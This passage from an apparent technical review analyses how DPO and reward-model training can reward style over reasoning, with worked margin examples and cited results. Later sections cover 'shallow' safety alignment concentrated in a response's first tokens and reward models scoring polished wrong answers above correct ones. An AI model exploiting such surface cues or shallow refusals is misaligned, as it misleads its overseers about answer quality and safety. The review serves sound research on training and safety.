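When p is 0.8, the average signal is 0.32, or 64% of its starting value. The signal is 0.2 for pairs the cue ranks correctly and 0.8 for pairs it ranks wrongly, so training concentrates on the pairs the model can't rank correctly by style alone. When p is 0.99, only 4% of the starting signal remains. The cue can remove almost all of the training signal for reasoning only if it ranks very few pairs wrongly.

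In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed this sequence in reward models. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as the preference labels. Very early in training, the model correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model's choices were at first more correlated with length and formatting than the human votes were, but this correlation weakened as training went on.

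So the model learned the easy cue first, but it kept learning because the exceptions still produced a training signal. Its loss on tests with deliberately planted errors and off-topic answers also kept falling as the data grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may be vulnerable to such answers because they have had too little training, which fits the theory of Marty and colleagues. But most preference datasets are far smaller, and a model trained on one may stop in the early phase.

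Exceptions help because each pair has its own loss. The personas that Im and Li trained two at a time also had separate losses, since each statement belonged to one persona. Learning the easier persona did not saturate the loss on the harder one's statements, so their experiment shows competition over shared parameters but not starvation.

### Other losses and reward models

DPO's signal never quite reaches zero, and if a dataset always prefers one response to another, the ideal margin is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, criticize DPO on this ground. Most pairs have only one label, so even a preference that 80% of people share can look unanimous, and the model may then drift far from the reference model whatever the value of β. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO),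 sets a finite target for the margin:

Loss = (F_desc + F_reason − 1/(2τ))²

The setting τ plays a role like β's. With a target of 30, the signal falls linearly as the total margin grows, reaches zero at 30 and reverses beyond it.

Replacing DPO with IPO doesn't change how the segments of a single pair share the margin. Any loss that depends only on the total margin multiplies both segments' gradients by the same number, so with the same k values IPO also ends at 24 and 6. Changing this split requires weighting the segments differently. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, as different functions of the total margin. SLiC's multiplier stays constant until the margin reaches a threshold, then drops to zero. DPO behaves much like IPO when the margin is small. Tang and colleagues found that the methods reached similar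 trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model when each used a suitable β. They measured overall performance rather than individual segments, but their result gives little reason to expect a large difference between the methods.

IPO can behave differently across pairs. For example, two pairs may call for the same reasoning, but with descriptions that differ in the first pair and are identical in the second. In the second pair, the reasoning has to supply the whole target margin of 30. It therefore also supplies 30 in the first pair, where anything the description adds overshoots the target, so IPO eventually pulls the description's margin back to zero. DPO has no target, so it never reduces the description's margin, although the reasoning's margin eventually outgrows it. IPO's finite target works somewhat like Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs.

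However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant margin to the reference model's preference. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this margin, a model with zero loss still ranks the pair wrongly.

RLHF first trains a reward model on the preferences, then uses it to train the language model, and starvation can occur in the first stage. The reward model trains on −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), the same logistic loss as DPO, with scores in place of log-ratios. If formatting is enough to separate the scores, the signal for learning to judge the reasoning shrinks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the label records only which response won, not why. If most preferred responses are polite, the reward model may give politeness more weight even on prompts where it is irrelevant.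 *Patterning in Practice* (2026) similarly argues that reward models pick up surface cues because those cues predict the preferred response in the training data.

At the second stage, many methods, including the one Wang and colleagues use, compare the reward model's score for each new response with the average score for several responses to the same prompt. If all the responses describe the kitchen equally well, the description adds the same amount to each score and doesn't affect the comparison. Mastering the description therefore doesn't weaken the signal for reasoning, as it does in DPO. But this helps only if the reward model scores good reasoning higher than bad reasoning. If it has mostly learned formatting, reinforcement learning will mostly improve formatting.

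Another weakness of the second stage is that one score covers the whole response. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that this leaves it unclear which parts earned the reward. For example, an irrelevant greeting in a response with excellent reasoning gets credit along with the reasoning. This makes learning noisier, but the greeting's credit should average out over many responses if greetings are unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

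### When the reasoning loses out

The description crowds out the reasoning in DPO only if it has the larger gradient, points to the preferred response in nearly every pair, and keeps adding margin until the loss saturates. Early stopping, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as a standard defence against overfitting, limits the damage even when the first two conditions hold. The damage is also smaller when the two segments' gradients point in the same direction.

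The mathematics datasets of Curci and colleagues, in which one model wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, come closest to meeting these conditions. In one dataset, formatting alone ranked every pair correctly, so there were no exceptions to maintain the signal. In the other, formatting ranked 83% of pairs correctly. If it acted as a single yes-or-no cue, the formula above would leave 56% of the starting signal for everything else. Two datasets for the same kind of task can therefore differ greatly in how much reasoning a model can still learn from them after it has learned the style.

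Shen and colleagues' claim is about descriptions rather than formatting, and descriptions of two different kitchens have little in common. It is therefore harder to see how a single descriptive cue could rank nearly every pair, unless the preferred descriptions are consistently longer or more detailed. A model could still memorize individual descriptions if it trained on the same pairs many times.

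## How to measure which part was reinforced

To find out whether descriptions crowd out reasoning in a real model, researchers have to measure which part of the response training reinforced. "Reinforced" can mean at least three things:

- The given text became more likely. The model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response, or to a segment of it, than it did before training.
- The model produces such text more often. For example, more of its own responses open politely or include a calculation.
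- That part of the model's output became better. Its descriptions are more accurate, or its reasoning contains fewer errors.

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the training data. Training therefore affects what the model writes, and the quality of that writing, indirectly.

### Likelier, more frequent or better

Training can make a text much more likely and still leave it too improbable for the model to write in practice. If a line of reasoning has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the reference model, a log-ratio of 23 raises it to only about 10⁻²⁰. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found a milder case when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. With β at 0.1, the preferred response became more probable relative to the rejected one in 71.8% of held-out pairs, but it was the more probable of the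 two in only 49.5%. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both responses may lose probability even when the preferred one rises relative to the other.

Raising the probability of preferred text further doesn't always improve the model. When Liu and colleagues lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005, the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more probable than the rejected one rose from 60.5% to 70.4%. But the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares its answers with a GPT-4 model's, fell from 16.25 to 12.36.

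A model's outputs can also get worse while their average log-ratio rises. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write database queries without any reasoning text. The average log-ratio of queries sampled regularly from the model, scaled by β, kept rising after the queries' accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Over all of DPO training, the average query grew from 173 to 219 characters, and the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%.

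Conversely, a model's reasoning can improve while the reasoning in the training example becomes less likely. A model trained on the kitchen example might learn to estimate the island's height from a nearby door. If that works better than its old method, its reasoning has improved, even if the bar stool calculation is now less likely. The model may also write as many calculations as before but make fewer mistakes in them.

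### Log-ratios by segment and by token

The most direct measure of whether a text became more likely is its log-ratio. The segment margin is the difference between the two responses in the log-ratio summed over a segment. In the earlier example, the margins were 24 for the description and 6 for the reasoning. Suppose that in both responses the description has 100 tokens and the reasoning has 300. The margin per token is then 0.24 for the description and 0.02 for the reasoning, so the description's margin is 4 times as large in total but 12 times as large per token.

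The total margin shows how much each segment contributes to ranking the pair, but it tends to be larger for long segments. The average margin per token corrects for length but can hide a large change in one place. For example, if the reasoning's whole margin of 6 comes from one wrong sign, the model has learned exactly what it should, but the average over the reasoning's 300 tokens is only 0.02.

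Log-ratios are also noisier at some tokens than at others. *Se-DPO* measured how much each token's log-ratio fluctuated over the second half of training and found larger fluctuations where the reference model was less certain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. A reasoning step with many plausible continuations may therefore have a large log-ratio partly by chance. But the noise in neighbouring tokens was almost independent, so much of it should cancel when researchers add up the log-ratios over a long segment.

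A more serious problem is that an early segment can get credit for what comes after it. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for a fully trained model,

β × log-ratio of a token = reward for the token + value after it − value before it

The value of a partial response is roughly the reward the model can still expect from the rest. A token that earns no reward itself can therefore have a large log-ratio if it leads to better text.

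For example, suppose judges care only about the reasoning. The reference model mentions the bar stools in half of its descriptions and gives a generic description in the other half. It reasons correctly 80% of the time after mentioning the stools and 30% of the time after a generic description. A model trained to reason correctly every time, while otherwise staying as close as possible to the reference model, will mention the stools in 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%, of its responses. The description's margin is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98, although no judge gave it any credit.

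Rafailov and colleagues also prove that moving rewards between tokens in this way leaves the preferences between whole responses unchanged, so we can't tell from the labels which segment earned the reward. A log-ratio shows where the model changed, but a large margin for the description doesn't prove that the model has learned to favor descriptions for their own sake.

### Divergence and quality scores

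KL divergence by position compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one in the text. It can therefore detect changes that the segment margin misses, such as changes in an opening that both responses share.

Divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it was an improvement or a deterioration. Token positions also don't line up with segments, since the fiftieth token may belong to the description in one response and to the reasoning in another. Researchers would have to mark the segments first and then average the divergence within each one.

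Most of the tokens in such an average may again be ones that barely changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured a symmetric variant of KL divergence in models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another.

The result also depends on whose text researchers measure. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied a small model before and after it learned from another model's token probabilities. The log-probability changed by more than 1 for 8.5% of the tokens in the trained model's responses and 7.1% of those in the original model's. Many tokens in the original model's responses became less likely after training. Neither paper studied DPO, but researchers face the same choice there. Measuring the responses in the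 preference dataset shows how training changed the probability of that text, while measuring new responses shows what the model now tends to write.

Researchers can measure whether each part of a model's responses improved by having a judge score it before and after training. This comes closest to what developers care about, but the judge may be biased, and its scales may not be comparable across parts. For example, if descriptions already score 9 out of 10 before training, they can gain only one point. Reasoning may also improve only because the description before it is more accurate. Researchers can check this by having the original and trained models continue from the same description.

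Measuring which part was reinforced requires comparing the trained model with the earlier one. *Se-DPO* reports that its model scored 9.62 for writing but only 3.90 for mathematics on MT-Bench, a test scored out of 10. These scores don't show that training improved style at the expense of reasoning, because the paper gives no scores by category for the original model or for standard DPO. The original model may have been just as weak at mathematics. In a version of the database experiment with reasoning text, DPO corrected 12 of 30 errors in handling missing or duplicate values but only 3 of 24 in complex operations. These rates don't include any new errors that training introduced, which also need to be counted.

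### Crossed pairs

A crossed pair tests manner against reasoning directly by combining the manner of one response with the reasoning of the other and measuring which combination the model prefers. In the 24-and-6 example, manner means the description. The table compares three responses with the original rejected one, using β = 0.1 and assuming that the margins add.

| Description | Reasoning | Margin over the rejected response | Probability of ranking above it |
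|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Preferred | 30 | 0.95 |
| Preferred | Rejected | 24 | 0.92 |
| Rejected | Preferred | 6 | 0.65 |

The better description alone gives almost the same result as the complete preferred response. The crossed pair compares the second row with the third. The margin is 24 − 6 = 18 in favour of the good description with the bad reasoning, so that response is preferred with a probability of 0.86. A model can therefore rank the original pair correctly with a probability of 0.95 and still usually prefer bad reasoning when it comes with a good description.

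If the log-ratio of the reasoning depends on the description before it, the margins in the second and third rows won't add up to the margin in the first. The size of the discrepancy shows how much the context matters. Swapping segments can also produce odd text, such as a calculation based on bar stools that the description never mentioned, and the model's preference may partly reflect that oddity.

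The largest test of this kind, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), varies the style of whole responses. It uses correct and incorrect answers to about 1,300 prompts, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. It compares every correct version with every incorrect one. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with one wrong word. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

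They also tested models trained with DPO, using the log-ratio as the score. Because log-ratios start at zero, these results reflect what DPO changed rather than what the reference model already preferred. One such model, Tulu-2-DPO-13B, chose the correct answer 86.9% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, 66.7% when the styles matched, and 37.7% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. Of the 20 models with the best overall scores, 13 did worse in the last case than the 50% expected from guessing. But preference training doesn't always lead a model to put elaborate style above correctness, since one chat model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 57.5% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 69.4% when the incorrect one did.

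*RM-Bench* can't fully separate style from reasoning, because the concise versions are summaries. Summarizing shortened correct mathematics answers from an average of 500 tokens to 319, and may have removed some reasoning steps. More recent results don't show how far the problem persists. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that lists the differences between two responses before judging them. The model reached 76.1% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 70.1% for the best model in 2024, but they report only averages that mix easy and hard pairings.

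Crossed pairs also need a check that the good and bad reasoning don't themselves differ in style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports two such checks on its own test pairs. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of function words, identified the preferred responses with at most 65% accuracy. Paraphrasing the responses changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points.

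### What token-level studies have found

In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues averaged the log-ratio for each token in the vocabulary over UltraFeedback's validation set. The probabilities of a small share of tokens changed greatly, and lowering β increased that share. Among the tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the one whose probability fell most was the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response. With β at 0.01, the average response grew from 205 to 359 tokens.

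So one of the largest changes was to the decision to end the response, not to description or reasoning. A change to a single token of this kind can lengthen every other segment. The study doesn't show how the rest of the change was distributed within responses, because it averaged each token over all the places where it occurred. For example, it averaged plus signs in correct calculations together with those in wrong ones.

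Rafailov and colleagues give the main argument that DPO can find the tokens that matter. They prove that a language model's token log-ratios can represent any set of preferences that arises from rewards for individual tokens. So in principle, DPO can learn that a response lost because of one wrong number. When they put a false salary and then a false position into a summary of a job offer, the position still stood out, so the first error didn't prevent the model from detecting the second. But the proof doesn't show what DPO will learn from a particular dataset. If polite openings and correct calculations always occur together, the labels are consistent with rewarding either one.

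*Se-DPO* (August 2026) tracked which tokens changed most during training, following 200 examples through 15 checkpoints as Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on 2,000 pairs with standard DPO. It compared the 20% of tokens with the largest log-ratios, positive or negative, early and late in training. The two sets overlapped by 56%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Much of the early pattern therefore persisted, but many of the tokens that changed most early on were later replaced by others.

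A separate run used the paper's own method, which learns a weight for each token. The early weights correlated with the final ones at 0.493, and the top 20% overlapped by 33.6%. These figures describe the learned weights, not the log-ratios under standard DPO. In code, the method tended to give more weight to variable names than to comment markers, which suggests it can pick out meaningful tokens.

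*Se-DPO* doesn't sort the tokens into segments, so the shift doesn't show whether the model learned descriptions before reasoning. The early tokens could just as well be the easiest parts of the reasoning. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) uses the same token log-ratios to find and penalize suspicious tokens in rejected responses, but it doesn't compare segments either.

### The missing comparison

Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, come closest to a direct comparison. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite answers from a mathematics forum into three segments: a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the final answer. They defined each segment's margin as above, trained models on one segment's margin at a time, and measured accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

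For Qwen2.5-7B, training only on the restatement raised average accuracy by 4.46 percentage points, training only on the reasoning raised it by 0.98, and training only on the final answer lowered it by more than 6. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the restatement lowered accuracy by 1.96 points and training on the reasoning raised it by 1.57, although that gain came almost entirely from one competition test.

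The Qwen result suggests that reinforcing one part of a response can improve another, since the model got more answers right after training only on restatements. It doesn't show which segment standard DPO reinforces, because Kachroo and colleagues report accuracy rather than segment margins. GPT-4.1 also had instructions to keep the preferred version better, so it partly created the differences between segments. Shen and colleagues do use score gaps to compare descriptions with reasoning, but only in the training responses.

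None of these studies reports segment margins during an ordinary DPO run. A direct test would record these margins at regular intervals on held-out pairs and on crossed pairs made from the same segments. It would also score the descriptions and reasoning in the model's own responses before and after training. DPO already computes the token log-ratios at every training step, so most of the extra work would be marking the segments and judging the model's responses.

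## Opening words and preambles

Researchers have more often compared the start of a response with the rest of it, because counting tokens is easier than marking segments. Several have found that training changes the first few words the most. If those words are only a polite preamble, this finding supports the claim that preference training strengthens style and neglects reasoning. But an opening can also contain the answer or determine the rest of the response.

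### Training on the first half

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of each response is needed for preference training. The researchers cut both responses in every pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens, then trained reward models on the shortened responses, starting from Gemma-2B, a small open model. They tested the reward models on the complete responses in RewardBench. The table gives the overall scores in percent.

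| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Half of each response worked about as well as the whole for three of the datasets, and better for RLHFlow. Qi, Qiu and colleagues suspected that the pattern might come from language models writing one token after another, so they added the fourth dataset, SHP, whose responses were written by people. The pattern was just as clear there.

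The overall scores hide large changes in opposite directions across categories. When the Skywork reward model was trained on only the first 40% of each response, its accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Halving the RLHFlow responses raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 59.8% to 83.7% and changed accuracy in the other categories by less than three points. If the first half of a response contained mostly style, a reward model trained on it should have become worse at judging reasoning. That happened with UltraFeedback, where accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.8% at the 40% cut. With SHP it stayed near 55%, which is already close to chance.

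Half a response also contains much more than a preamble. If a response has 100 tokens of description followed by 300 of reasoning, the first half includes a third of the reasoning, and only the cut to 25% removes all of it. That cut lowered the overall score for all four datasets. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 87% with the first 40% and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth preserved a little over half of the advantage over guessing. Some of that may come from length, because the longer response stays longer when both are cut to the same percentage.

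Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's. They report length-controlled win rates, which correct for GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 21.45 |
| DPO on whole responses | 24.90 |
| DPO on the first 50% | 25.19 |
| DPO on the first 40% | 24.85 |
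| DPO on the first 33% | 23.51 |
| DPO on the first 25% | 21.13 |

DPO on whole responses gained only 3.45 points, so there was little gain for truncation to remove, and the 0.29-point lead of DPO on half-length responses over DPO on whole ones is too small to mean much. The model trained on only the first quarter scored slightly below the model without DPO, so on this measure, at least, the openings alone taught it nothing useful.

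### Where the trained model differs

The idea of shallow alignment comes from safety research. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. For both models, the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than later on.

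They trace this to the training data. People who write examples for SFT have no reason to write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces harmful text whose later tokens would need correcting. To test a remedy, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The divergence at later positions rose considerably, so training could change the model's behavior there when the data included suitable examples. The model's win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

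Qi, Qiu and colleagues found a similar curve on ordinary requests. Across responses to 1,000 instructions, the divergence between a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model and its SFT predecessor started high and then declined. They also had the DPO model write the first part of each response and the SFT model write the rest. For a given divergence from the SFT model, these responses got higher reward-model scores than responses generated by blending the two models at every token. This is stronger evidence than the curve alone because it shows that the changed openings led to text the reward model preferred.

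DPO may still change behavior further into a response than the training that produced the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models, because every rejected response gives the model a complete text to avoid. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely the tokens of 200 unsafe responses became after training. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, a factor of about 27 in probability. Training in stages lowered it by 9.0. The paper presents the staged result as a gain in depth, but standard DPO had already caused a large change well beyond the opening. The measurement covers only rejected responses like those in the training data.

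### Why opening tokens have larger gradients

One cause of shallow alignment follows from the way a model computes probabilities. The softmax function turns the last layer's token scores, called logits and written z_v for token v, into probabilities:

p_v = e^(z_v) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Let p be the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. Its log-probability is its own logit minus the logarithm of the sum. If its own logit rises slightly, the log-probability rises 1 − p times as much. If the logit of another token v rises, the log-probability falls p_v times as much. The gradient with respect to the logits lists all these rates, and its length is

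‖gradient‖ = √[(1 − p)² + sum of p_v² over the other tokens]

The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the sum of their squares lies between zero and (1 − p)². Therefore

1 − p ≤ ‖gradient‖ ≤ √2 × (1 − p)

*ProFit* (2026) derives the lower limit for SFT, and *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the upper limit for reinforcement learning. Both limits also apply to DPO, because its gradient combines the gradients of the same token log-probabilities.

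A token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of at most 0.014, while a token with a probability of 0.3 has a gradient of at least 0.7, about 50 times as large. The rest of the network can enlarge or shrink these gradients before they reach the parameters, so the ratio doesn't carry over exactly. But these limits fit the finding in *ConfPO* that confidently predicted tokens have smaller gradients.

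A model would then learn openings faster if later tokens were more predictable, and in refusals they are. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each token. In both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply after the first positions and then stabilized. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can largely predict the rest. Lyu and colleagues also prove that if the later tokens are almost certain, their gradients almost vanish at the start of training, under both SFT and DPO.

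The measured probabilities were well short of certainty. Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text and take their measurements to support a weaker version of the assumption. If the average probability is 0.5, the limits above imply that the later tokens' average gradient is at least 0.5. No token's gradient can exceed √2 (about 1.41), so an opening token's gradient can be at most 2.8 times that average. There are also far more later tokens than opening ones. Predictability probably contributes to shallow alignment, but on these numbers it can't by itself explain a concentration on the first few tokens.

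Repetition may explain much of the rest. In tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If preferred responses begin in so few ways, the pushes on their opening tokens add up across the dataset, as with the greeting in the earlier example, while the pushes on later tokens vary with the request.

Under the DPO loss, a single token can also account for most of the margin. If training lowers the probability of a rejected response's first token from 0.5 to one in a billion, that token adds 20 to the margin, as much as all four segments together in the first kitchen example.

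*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation: early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency in the loss. This is less convincing because a transformer, the usual type of language model, processes all positions of a text in parallel during training, and each position passes through the same number of layers.

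### Unpredictable tokens within reasoning

Predictability varies over the course of a response rather than simply increasing from start to end. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of reasoning. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and rises with uncertainty. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while a fifth were above 0.672. The uncertain tokens include what the paper calls forking tokens, where the reasoning can branch.

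Many of these forks come at the start of a reasoning step. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a small Qwen model to compute the probability of each token in larger models' reasoning. The first token of a step tended to be harder to predict than the later ones. In the step "But again, only some cases are covered", the first token had a log-probability of −6.69, or a probability of about 0.1%, while one of the later tokens had a probability of 90%.

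A long chain of reasoning has an opening at each step, and the softmax limits predict a large gradient at each one. This suggests that training will act more on the choice of the next step than on the routine text that carries it out, but it gives no reason to expect the model to learn reasoning as a whole slowly. With a wrong sign in a proof, the large gradient could be in either response. If the model was confident of the correct sign, the wrong sign in the rejected response has a low probability and therefore a large gradient. If the model was confident of the wrong sign, the correct sign in the preferred response has the large gradient.

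### Early and superficial

Three responses to the question about the kitchen island could begin as follows:

- "Happy to help with that."
- "I'll compare it with the bar stools."
- "It is about 95 cm high."

The first is a courtesy, the second is a plan, and the third is the answer itself. If training made any of them much more likely, a curve of KL divergence by position would show a peak at the start. Only the first would be a change of style, and the third would change the substance of the response. Even then, the reasoning after the answer might not improve, because an explanation that follows the answer can't have helped the model find it.

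Refusals are the best-documented case of an opening that determines the substance of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave harmful requests to base models without safety training. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of the requests, but for only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how much of the change should fall on the opening. Suppose training turned the Llama base model into one that never gives a harmful response but otherwise stays as close to the base model as possible. Such a model keeps the relative probabilities of all the harmless responses and scales them up. The base model's responses are harmless 31.4% of the time overall and 97.9% of the time after the apology. For a harmless response that starts with the apology, the log-ratios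 are then

Whole response: log(1 / 0.314) = 1.16

Opening: log(0.979 / 0.314) = 1.14

Everything after the opening: log(1 / 0.979) = 0.02

About 98% of the change falls on the first few words, although the training goal concerned the whole response. Successful training would therefore produce a peak at the start here, so the peak doesn't by itself show that the model learned a shortcut. The calculation only covers responses that begin with a refusal. It doesn't show that successful training would also produce the low divergence that Qi, Panda and colleagues found in the later parts of harmful answers. A model that had fully learned the goal would keep steering those parts back towards a refusal.

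If the peak in divergence is caused by the decision whether to refuse, and not by its position in the response, it should move when the decision moves. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the conversation before it decides. The divergence between the models with and without safety training was then spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and faded afterwards. Both of these models differed from the base model from the first position, because the base model starts answering at once.

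In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts. It stayed low on general prompts, so the training had not simply altered everything the model wrote. Sun and colleagues trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the answer. After a short stage of SFT, they used reinforcement learning in which a judge scored several things separately, including whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety and whether the answer agreed with the reasoning.

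Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, report a similar result with a method that involves no training. They use a reward model to guide changes to all the positions of a finished response together. In their example, the divergence from the original response was around 5 at most positions and close to 8 at some later ones. Changes in a model's output therefore don't have to be concentrated at the start, but neither this method nor the reinforcement learning of Sun and colleagues uses DPO's single loss for the whole response.

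Sun and colleagues also report results for DPO, with preferences based only on whether a response was safe. They used a benchmark that scores the safety of the reasoning and the answer separately.

| Model size | Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 51.0% | 11.0% |
| | DPO | 97.9% | 30.1% |
| | SAVeR² | 95.8% | 30.6% |
| 7 billion | None | 71.8% | 24.6% |
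| | DPO | 96.1% | 29.4% |
| | SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% |
| 14 billion | None | 85.1% | 38.4% |
| | DPO | 96.3% | 33.9% |
| | SAVeR² | 99.8% | 76.3% |

In the two larger models, DPO made the answers much safer but left the quality of the reasoning roughly unchanged. This is close to what the claim about easy segments predicts, except that the reasoning came first in the response and the answer came last. The labels alone may explain the result, since they didn't reward good reasoning separately. In the smallest model, DPO nearly tripled the reasoning score and matched SAVeR², so training with a single label for the whole response can sometimes improve the reasoning along with the answer.

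## Length and style in preference data

When DPO made models' answers safer without improving their reasoning, the labels recorded only whether a response was safe. The labels may also be the reason when preference training produces a model that writes attractively but reasons no better than before. If they reward little besides style, the model has learned the wrong target well. The learning is uneven only if the labels reward both style and substance and the model has learned style first.

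| Test | Labels reward mainly style | Labels reward both, but the model learns style first |
|---|---|---|
| Judges choose between a plain response with good reasoning and a polished one with bad reasoning | They choose the polished one | They choose the good reasoning, although the model prefers the polished response |
| Training continues, or the dataset grows | The reasoning stays much the same | The reasoning improves later |
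| Developers train only on pairs with matching style | The model learns little, because the remaining labels are close to random | The model learns to judge the reasoning |

The third test has a weakness: a model may also learn little from matched pairs because their reasoning is too hard for it.

If the labels reward mainly style, more training on them strengthens the bias. Developers then need different labels, which they can get, for example, by giving judges clearer instructions or using other judges. If the model learns style first, developers can keep the labels and change the pairs or the loss, or train for longer if the training signal hasn't saturated.

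### How length enters the DPO loss

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so its length can affect the margin regardless of its content. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of every token to 0.02. A 300-token response then scores 6 and a 200-token one scores 4. If the longer response is the preferred one, the margin is 2, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. At −0.02 per token, the scores are −6 and −4, so the shorter response scores higher. DPO can therefore use a length difference to increase the margin whether the preferred response is longer or shorter.

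Length normalization divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|:

Loss = −log σ(β × [LR(y⁺) / |y⁺| − LR(y⁻) / |y⁻|])

Both responses in the example now score 0.02, so a uniform change produces no margin. But because the normalized score is an average over tokens, a decisive error counts for less in a longer response. A wrong sign has one-fifth as much weight in a 1,000-token proof as in a 200-token one. And if judges prefer long answers, the model can still learn to favour the phrases that make answers long.

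Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers involves a similar choice. GRPO, a widely used method, divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token response gets half the penalty of a token in an equally wrong 500-token one. DAPO instead gives every token the same weight. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, compared the two on eight mathematics benchmarks with three sizes of Qwen2.5. The two methods' average scores never differed by more than 0.6 points. A version that learns during training how much weight to give long responses beat GRPO by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

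A length penalty is the other common correction. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted a cost α for every token from the reward in RLHF and derived the matching DPO loss:

Loss = −log σ(β × [LR(y⁺) − LR(y⁻)] + α × [|y⁺| − |y⁻|])

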